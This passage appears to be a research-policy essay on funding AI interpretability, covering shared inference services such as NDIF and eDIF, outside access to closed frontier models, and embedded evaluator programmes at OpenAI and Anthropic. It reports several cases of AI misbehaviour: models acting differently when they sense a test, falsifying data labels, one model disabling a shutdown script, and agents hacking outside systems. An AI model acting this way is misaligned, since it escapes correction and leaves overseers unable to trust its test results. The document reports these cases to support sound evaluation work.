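The developers also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals had to send activations to the researcher's computer and back.

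These results probably exaggerate the benefit for a researcher who spends a whole day on one model, since that researcher would load it only once on their own machine. The results may understate the benefit for the largest models, because the comparison with a conventional machine stopped at 66 billion parameters. A popular model can also have a queue, so a researcher with a private copy may sometimes get an answer sooner.

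### Who runs NDIF, and on what?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its $9 million grant in May 2024. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record, lists a four-year term from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. That averages $2.25 million a year. NSF pays in instalments and had committed $6.19 million by August 2025.

Northeastern University writes NDIF's software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois provides the computers. A network of 63 universities and colleges helps with training. NDIF lists three software engineers, an outreach manager, its director, David Bau, and four other professors. In Northeastern's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024), Bau compares the service to "running an AI with its head stuck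 in an MRI machine," except that researchers can read every neuron.

NDIF planned to use DeltaAI, a new computer that NCSA was about to launch, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. By 2026 NDIF credited Delta, an older machine at the same centre, for its computing power. Delta has since gained nodes (separate computers within the larger system) that suit very large models. Each has eight H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the weights of Llama 405B fit on one node. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists four 96-gigabyte GPUs on each DeltaAI node, so the same model would need three nodes there.

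NDIF uses one of Delta's eight H200 nodes and six smaller nodes, which gives it 32 GPUs altogether. In June 2026 NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot". Llama 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, were only "warm", which presumably means that the server has to load them before use. Even if DeepSeek R1 takes only one byte per parameter, the two would need

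810 + 671 = 1,481 gigabytes,

which is more than the H200 node can hold. NDIF's greatest advantage is that it keeps models loaded, but it may not be able to do this for the models that take longest to load.

Larger models will make the shortage worse. Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, have a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model that size would fill nearly two H200 nodes. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* includes an image generator among its examples. But an open model has to fit on NDIF's hardware, and NDIF could load a closed one only if its developer cooperated.

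### Is anyone using it?

NDIF's computers are free for researchers and students who have an American affiliation or collaborator. People who don't want to write code can run experiments in Workbench, a web application. NDIF's online chat community had more than 1,200 members by June 2026.

In April 2026 NDIF listed 32 papers under research using the service. Its home page gives a figure of more than 110, but this also covers papers that used NNsight, which anyone can run on their own machine. If NDIF had spent half of its grant by April 2026, the cost was about

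$4.5 million ÷ 32 ≈ $140,000 per paper,

or about $41,000 on the broader count. The equivalent figure for the brain-data format NWB was roughly $22,000. NWB had been in wide use for several years, though, whereas NDIF first had to build its service, so its cost per paper should fall. The $9 million also leaves out the value of the computing time on Delta.

It is unclear who will fund NDIF after its grant ends in April 2028. The service could lose its hardware eight months earlier. The *CiDeR Resource Detail* from ACCESS, the programme that coordinates NSF-funded research computing, listed Delta's GPU system as in production only until 31 August 2027. NSF could extend that date, or NDIF could move to DeltaAI.

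The software is more likely to last than the service. NNsight would still run on researchers' own machines if the service ended. NDIF has also published the code for its servers, and a German university has already used it to set up its own service.

### A six-week trial in Europe

Ansbach University of Applied Sciences ran the pilot for a European version, *eDIF*, from 12 May to 25 June 2025, as part of a master's programme. The pilot used one server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. The organisers advertised by email and on Discord and received 29 applications. They chose 16 researchers from Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, partly based on whether their experiments would run on the server.

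Activity was low at first and rose to more than 700 requests on one day in late June. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some crashed when the software had spread them over several GPUs. Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, so it helps to return as little data as possible.

Users rated the service an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how easy it was to learn and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 percent, and one person estimated more than 50 percent. All wanted to keep their access. But the organisers acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and the time estimates would fit a total of only six respondents (three, two and one). People who had given up on the service were probably less likely to reply.

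The server also wasted much of its memory, because two models could not share a GPU. The table compares the memory set aside for each of the three main models with the size of its weights, assuming two bytes per parameter.

| Model | GPUs | Memory set aside | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16.1 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141.2 GB |
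| Total | 8 | 384 GB | 157.5 GB |

The weights filled only about 41 percent of the memory. Running experiments required some of the rest, but GPT-2 did not need 48 gigabytes. The organisers had to work out by trial and error how many GPUs each model needed.

Participants had free access to the 70-billion-parameter model but used it only occasionally, working mostly with GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model. This weakens the argument that hardware keeps researchers on small models. However, six weeks may have been too short to get beyond first experiments, and some participants asked for larger models, while others asked for modern small ones. A funder planning a similar service should find out which models researchers would use before buying hardware for the largest.

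### Why ordinary supercomputers are a poor fit

The Ansbach team also tried to run NDIF's software on a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen-Nürnberg, where they had access to eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, four times the memory of their own server. The software was written for Nvidia GPUs, but switching to AMD was fairly easy because PyTorch, the framework it is built on, handles most of the differences.

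The supercomputer's rules caused more trouble. NDIF's software comes in Docker containers, which bundle programs with everything they need to run, but the rules prohibited Docker because it can give users administrator rights. The team had to move the essential parts to another container system, Apptainer, and rewrite scripts and network settings by hand.

Time limits were a more basic obstacle. Each job on a supercomputer gets a fixed slot, after which the machines go to the next user, but a service like NDIF has to keep its models loaded while it waits for requests. The team got the core of the system working as a separate test and ran out of time to go further. A government that already owns a supercomputer therefore can't turn it into an interpretability service just by installing software. It would also have to reserve some of the machines permanently, as NCSA has done for NDIF.

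The participating institutions agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users after the pilot. The team was also negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to H200 GPUs and had applied for a grant to build tools that require no programming.

### Public computing for AI in 2026

NDIF is a small part of a larger American effort to give scientists access to AI computing. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads with 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors, offers computing time, data, software and models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, with NDIF among its projects. NSF now wants to turn NAIRR from a pilot into a lasting programme run by a new operations centre.

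A team with enough NAIRR time can load an open-weight model, install NNsight and study any of its activations. But the team has to do the engineering itself, and unless it gets a permanent reservation, it will face the same time limits as the Ansbach team.

Argonne National Laboratory has built an inference service that looks more like NDIF. It gives researchers in the US Department of Energy remote access to AI models, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). The annual report from ALCF, the Argonne computing facility that runs it, says the service supports teams on the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI. Slides from ALCF (2025) describe how the service keeps models loaded, passes each request to vLLM and returns the result. The available models included Llama 405B.

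For interpretability, the important difference is that Argonne's users get the model's answer and not the computation behind it.

| Service | Main users | What it provides | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator | Shared open-weight models | Yes, to read and change |
| eDIF | Selected researchers in Europe | Shared open-weight models, up to 70 billion parameters in the pilot | Yes, to read and change |
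| NAIRR | US researchers, teachers and students | Computing time, data and software | Yes, if users run an open-weight model themselves |
| Argonne's inference service | Department of Energy researchers | Answers from hosted models | No, in the design ALCF described in December 2025 |

At the time of the NDIF paper, programs like vLLM gave no access to a model's internals. NNsight can now read and change activations in models that run on vLLM, and Neuronpedia's interp-engine does something similar. Argonne already has the computers and the loaded models, so adding this access could be much cheaper than building another NDIF. Its engineers would still have to isolate users' code and limit how much data each experiment returns.

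## Can outsiders study the internals of closed frontier models?

Argonne could let its users read activations because it hosts open-weight models. Frontier models, the strongest ones, are mostly closed, and their owners rarely let outsiders see more than the output. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers about what research this prevents. Interpretability was among the areas that needed the deepest access, since researchers often have to change a model's internals as well as read them. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviours that only the most capable systems show.

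### When is an open-weight model good enough?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be more trustworthy because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

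All these estimates leave out the models companies keep for internal use. They also describe the best open-weight models, which are often too large for researchers to run. In June 2026, the models NDIF kept loaded were from 2024, so its users were about two years behind.

Whether researchers need access to a closed model depends on what they want to conclude. Someone developing a better sparse autoencoder can use an open-weight model, and should probably prefer one, because other groups can repeat the work. Someone studying an ability that only the strongest models have could wait a few months for an open-weight model that has it. But a finding about one model may not apply to another that a different company trained on different data. To learn whether a particular closed model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested, researchers have to examine that model, preferably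 before its release.

### What each level of access can establish

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can establish | When it might be enough |
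|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal documentation | That a dangerous ability exists, if they manage to trigger it | A minor update, or a low-risk model |
| 2. Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words; substantial documentation | More precise measurements, and likely weak points | A large gain in ability |
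| 3. White-box | Full internals, including activations, and the right to train the model further; comprehensive documentation | Whether hidden abilities or internal signs of deception lie behind safe-looking outputs | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Time matters too. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

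Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran into the limits of black-box testing when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, the low rates were therefore not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

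Deeper access can help researchers tell whether a model behaves well only because it is being observed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. The public can't edit a closed model's reasoning in this way.

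Models can also represent internally that they may be in a test without writing it down. Anthropic looked for this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of it in 6.5 percent of cases, about eight times the 0.8 percent in which the model's output mentioned the possibility. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns during a run, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, so the model seems to have been using the information.

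Anthropic ran those tests on its own model, and outsiders without access to the activations could not repeat them. Apollo Research therefore wants companies to give outside evaluators the same methods as internal evaluators, unless the companies can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such a rule, but its argument is good.

Companies take a risk when they grant such access. Even the probabilities of possible next words can reveal details of a model's design, and evaluators who work for several companies could leak one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks, partly by letting evaluators use white-box tools through a controlled interface that doesn't expose the weights.

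### OpenAI's four assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

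On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws partly on passages from the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; monitoring systems; some staff |
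| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar problems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts |
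| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

Goodfire's assignment is the only one focused on model internals, and also the least independent. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about them.

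Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's work runs for six weeks from early December, and it hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce's staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each staff member. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.

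### Who controls what they publish?

Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

Conversations with staff are subject to a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule prevents a mistaken casual remark from being published as a finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the information that its documents are least likely to contain.

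Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined. A larger restriction, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Outsiders know least about those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

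These terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and made all results from unreleased models confidential. OpenAI said this was to protect confidential information and check facts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw if the delay has a time limit.

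Critics mostly object that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise".

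OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. But Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilot but concludes that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

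### Anthropic's pledge

Altman was responding to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar promise on 12 September. Outside evaluators would have a permanent place inside Anthropic and could see whatever its own risk assessors see. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published.

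The first team came from METR, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its start on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, so the evaluators' freedom to publish is limited here too. But in November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that it alarmed people in the field, so Anthropic is evidently not blocking every uncomfortable finding.

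Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it believes that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. It acknowledges this problem and would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

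Employee-like access could include activations, which Anthropic's own researchers study routinely. But METR and Accenture's role is to assess risk, so a university group that wants to test whether its circuit-tracing method works on a frontier model needs a different arrangement.

### Booking time on someone else's model

A company could let visiting researchers study a closed model the way observatories share telescopes. Astronomers submit proposals, a committee of scientists ranks them, and the winners get a few nights on the instrument. The Allen Institute's OpenScope programme does something similar for brain recordings. Neither OpenAI's programme nor Anthropic's works like this at present.

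An independent committee would have to allocate the time, because a company that chose the projects could favour the ones least likely to embarrass it. The company could keep a veto on security grounds, as long as it had to give reasons and the committee published the number of refusals.

Visitors would also need a secure place to work. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including on-site document rooms, escorts, background checks, accounts that expire and logs of everything a visitor does. Many experiments would not require a visit, because a researcher could send code to the company and get back only a few numbers, as NDIF's users do. Someone would still have to check those numbers, because even the length of an activation vector reveals something about a model's design.

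A visitor facility would also have to keep the model available after the visit, because otherwise no second team could check the first team's results. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies keep old versions running for researchers after newer ones come out.

Researchers and the company would have to settle publication rights before the work began, since a doctoral student can't risk spending a year on results that the company might suppress. Apollo's terms are a good starting point. They allow redactions only for confidential information and include a right to explain the effect of those redactions. A visitor facility should add a fixed deadline for the company's review and let researchers publish results on unreleased models, at least after a delay.

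Independent funding need not be expensive by the industry's standards. Anthropic's expected spending with Accenture comes to

$1 billion ÷ 5 = $200 million a year,

or almost 90 times NDIF's average annual grant. A philanthropic or government fund could pay for the committee, the visitors and some support engineers, while the company supplied the model and the computing. The engineers matter because Charnock and colleagues warn that hosting outsiders takes up staff time that companies may not have.

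Persuading an AI company to take part would probably be harder than paying for the facility because the company, unlike a telescope's owner, might be harmed by what researchers find. It could reduce the risk by starting with a retired model, whose design secrets would be worth less. However, a closed model more than a year old would probably be weaker than the best open-weight models, so researchers would gain little from its abilities. The main attraction would be access to training records and earlier versions, which open-weight developers often don't release.

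## Where does the comparison between brains and AI models fail?

The main obstacle to studying a closed model is getting access to it. Researchers with an open-weight model don't have that problem, and they can see far more of the model than any neuroscientist can see of a brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that researchers can record every weight, every activation and every adjustment made during training. Since nothing about these systems is hidden, the paper attributes the difficulty of explaining them to their complexity. A funder who copied neuroscience too closely would therefore spend money on problems that interpretability doesn't have.

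### Better measurements would add little

The International Brain Laboratory's probes often landed some distance from their targets, and software then had to work out which neuron produced each spike. Neither problem arises in an AI model. A researcher can choose a layer and a word, read the exact activations, and run the sentence again with only one of them changed. A mouse can't repeat a trial under identical conditions, because by the second attempt it is less thirsty and has had more practice.

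An interpretability version of the Neuropixels project would therefore be a poor investment. But exact numbers can still mislead, as Jonas and Kording found with their perfect recordings of a chip. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the results of activation patching depend on how the researcher corrupts the input sentence and scores the model's answer. When a researcher removes an attention head, later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss. This may be why GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" after Makou and colleagues replaced the output of the three "name movers" with averages.

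Experiments on zebra finches misled neuroscientists into overestimating how much one brain region matters for singing. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts a bird's song, but birds with permanent damage there soon recover. In both neuroscience and interpretability, funding research into when interventions give the right answer would probably do more good than paying to record more data.

### A thousand copies of one animal

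The International Brain Laboratory spent six months standardising everything that might make mice in different laboratories behave differently. Interpretability researchers don't need to do this because they can download identical copies of a model for free. When two groups' results differ, an engineer can usually find the cause. Funders would therefore waste money by paying ten laboratories to repeat one experiment on one model.

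Neuroscientists who record from 139 mice can check whether a result holds across animals, but every downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 8B is identical. A result could be a quirk of one training run, so researchers who want to know whether it is general have to test separately trained models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the procedure a model uses for a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carried it out. If that is common, descriptions of procedures will stay useful for longer than lists of components, and funders should favour studies that compare several models.

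### Mice don't go out of date

Scientists were still reusing NeuroMorpho.Org's tracings of neurons 16 years after their colleagues had shared them. Suppose a catalogue costs $1 million to make. Over 16 years of use, that comes to $62,500 a year. If the catalogue describes an AI model that researchers abandon after 18 months, the cost is

$1 million ÷ 1.5 ≈ $667,000 a year.

Methods also become outdated quickly. In the three months between the Jacobian lens and the J++ lens, another improved version, the R-lens, appeared. The J++ lens incorporated the R-lens's improvement and did better than both predecessors in Anthropic's tests. Researchers could switch easily because the new lens has the same mathematical form as the original. A funder can reasonably ask for this kind of compatibility, even when nobody knows which method will work best.

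Old models can be scientifically useful. Researchers still test tools on GPT-2 small, and one of the most debated interpretability claims of 2026 came partly from revisiting an early image-recognition model. But findings about small, old models may not hold for the newest ones.

The archive that interpretability lacks could also be simpler than DANDI. Neuroscientists have to store voltages because nobody can record the same moment again, but anyone with a model's weights, the input text, the code and the settings can recompute its activations. A large model's activations for a short text can fill gigabytes, while the text takes a few kilobytes. An archive of scripts and exact model versions could therefore preserve most experiments in much less space, provided somebody keeps the weights available.

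### What should the field standardise?

Neuroscientists had agreed that spikes were worth recording long before anyone designed the NWB file format. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether to explain a model in terms of neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns. Hu and colleagues recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis to test each time.

Sparse autoencoders show how much research time an early choice can use up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to find a readable description of any activation. The team mostly measured how closely an autoencoder reproduced the original activations while using few features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the team didn't know what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned much more from trying the autoencoders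 on specific tasks.

| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Classifying text of a kind absent from the training examples | By and large no better than simpler classifiers |
| Making a model "unlearn" something | Poorly |
| Suppressing a model's awareness that it is in a test | No better than simple steering |
| Finding things nobody had thought to look for | Well; for example, they revealed a hidden goal and signs of planning |

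The third task came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction *v* in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted some of it, replacing each activation vector *x* with

*x* − *av*,

where *a* sets the strength. Misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. One direction was enough, without a dictionary of features.

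DeepMind's team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful for exploration, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset for it. The team deprioritized sparse autoencoders because it thought the field was overinvesting in them. Anthropic was more positive in June 2026, when its fellows were still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

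A funder would be unwise to make one kind of feature the official unit of interpretability. It would be safer to standardize tasks, because competing methods can attempt the same task. Researchers would also have found the problems with sparse autoencoders sooner if they had agreed on tasks.

### Two companies choose nearer goals

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start with a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team aims to know within two weeks whether an approach shows promise. A three-year grant for a single method would make it difficult to switch approaches that quickly.

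In one investigation, DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They never needed to look at its activations. Nanda also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead.

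Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December, says that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to decompose models into understandable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while also studying models at other levels of detail.

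Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to monitor activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Anthropic also needs researchers to investigate incidents such as its models' attacks on real computer systems, whose causes may depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

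These reasons concern urgency and don't show that reverse-engineering has failed. DeepMind's team is more pessimistic about the progress of reverse-engineering, but accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some researchers should continue it. One commenter on the team's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on a metric, only work that improves the metric will survive, whether or not it explains anything.

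Both objections are partly right. Companies with urgent safety problems are likely to underfund work that might take ten years, so philanthropic and government funders have a reason to support some of it. But DeepMind's experience in 2024 suggests that even long-term projects should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, a group that claims to understand part of a model could predict what the model will do in a new situation before running it.

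### Perhaps the neurons were readable all along

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated ones in the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI.

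One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both contain. Years ago, he found that almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. He has since retrained the model with an improved design, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but didn't mix unrelated concepts.

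He thinks many apparent mixtures in language models arise because neurons extend their role during training. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to also detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were arbitrary.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate half-neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of half-neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and another 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, and he advises against treating them as precise.

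Reactions varied widely, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

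More evidence appeared in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study of another Qwen model. In the part of the model that contains most of its neurons, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations each time the model ran. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. The 2.9 percent is an average, though, and a rare but dangerous behaviour could still depend on the weak activations. The team also acknowledges that some neurons combine unrelated roles.

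Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provided support from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" for two triggers that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

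*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful for safety. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a company that wants a good monitor would probably still train a classifier.

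Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because describing each part doesn't explain how the parts work together. It is also unknown whether the findings hold for closed models, whose designs are often secret. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) raises this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

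If Cammarata is right, public catalogues of neurons become easier to justify. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can produce different features, but everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons, so two teams could describe the same neuron and compare their descriptions. Such a catalogue would still apply to only one model, and the evidence is too new to justify abandoning other methods.

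### What do AI agents make cheap?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model that had read a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In another test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

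Safety researchers have also started to use automation. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable sentences. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the autoencoders revealed signs that the model recognised it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the system writing the sentences may describe thoughts the model never had, and that researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced a sentence.

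Accuracy of 95 percent sounds high, but it isn't enough for every purpose. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge makes 5 percent errors on both kinds of text. In 100,000 passages it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others. The share of its flags that are correct would be

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2 percent.

A description like this could help a researcher browsing a catalogue, but it would work poorly as an alarm. Automated descriptions can also be incomplete. The existing description of the "John" neuron covered what activated the neuron but didn't mention "John."

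FlyWire faced a similar situation once software had drafted the whole brain and the shortage was of people who could recognise mistakes. They don't have to inspect everything. If about a tenth of the labels in a catalogue are wrong, checking a random sample of 3,500 would normally measure the error rate to within one percentage point. At 28.5 minutes each, the time FlyWire's proofreaders spent per neuron, this would take

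3,500 × 0.475 hours ≈ 1,660 hours,

or less than one person-year, even for a catalogue of 64 million features. The sample wouldn't correct the wrong labels elsewhere, but it would tell users how far to trust them. Human checkers also provide some protection against errors that the AI describing a neuron and the AI judging the description both make.

AI agents may make the shortage of computing worse. On its busiest day, the European pilot handled just over 700 requests from its 16 researchers. One agent sending a request every minute would make 1,440 a day. Writing the code for an experiment is becoming easy, but running a model with a trillion parameters still requires expensive machines. Shared services will need to limit how much each agent can use.

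Agreed-upon tests need upkeep for a different reason, which is that a method can score well on them without working well elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now." It could score perfectly on a test full of such statements and fail on a model that deceives more carefully. AI agents can try thousands of variations until one scores well, so they will probably exploit weaknesses like this faster than people do. Somebody has to keep writing new questions and keep some of them secret, but this work attracts fewer grants than inventing methods.

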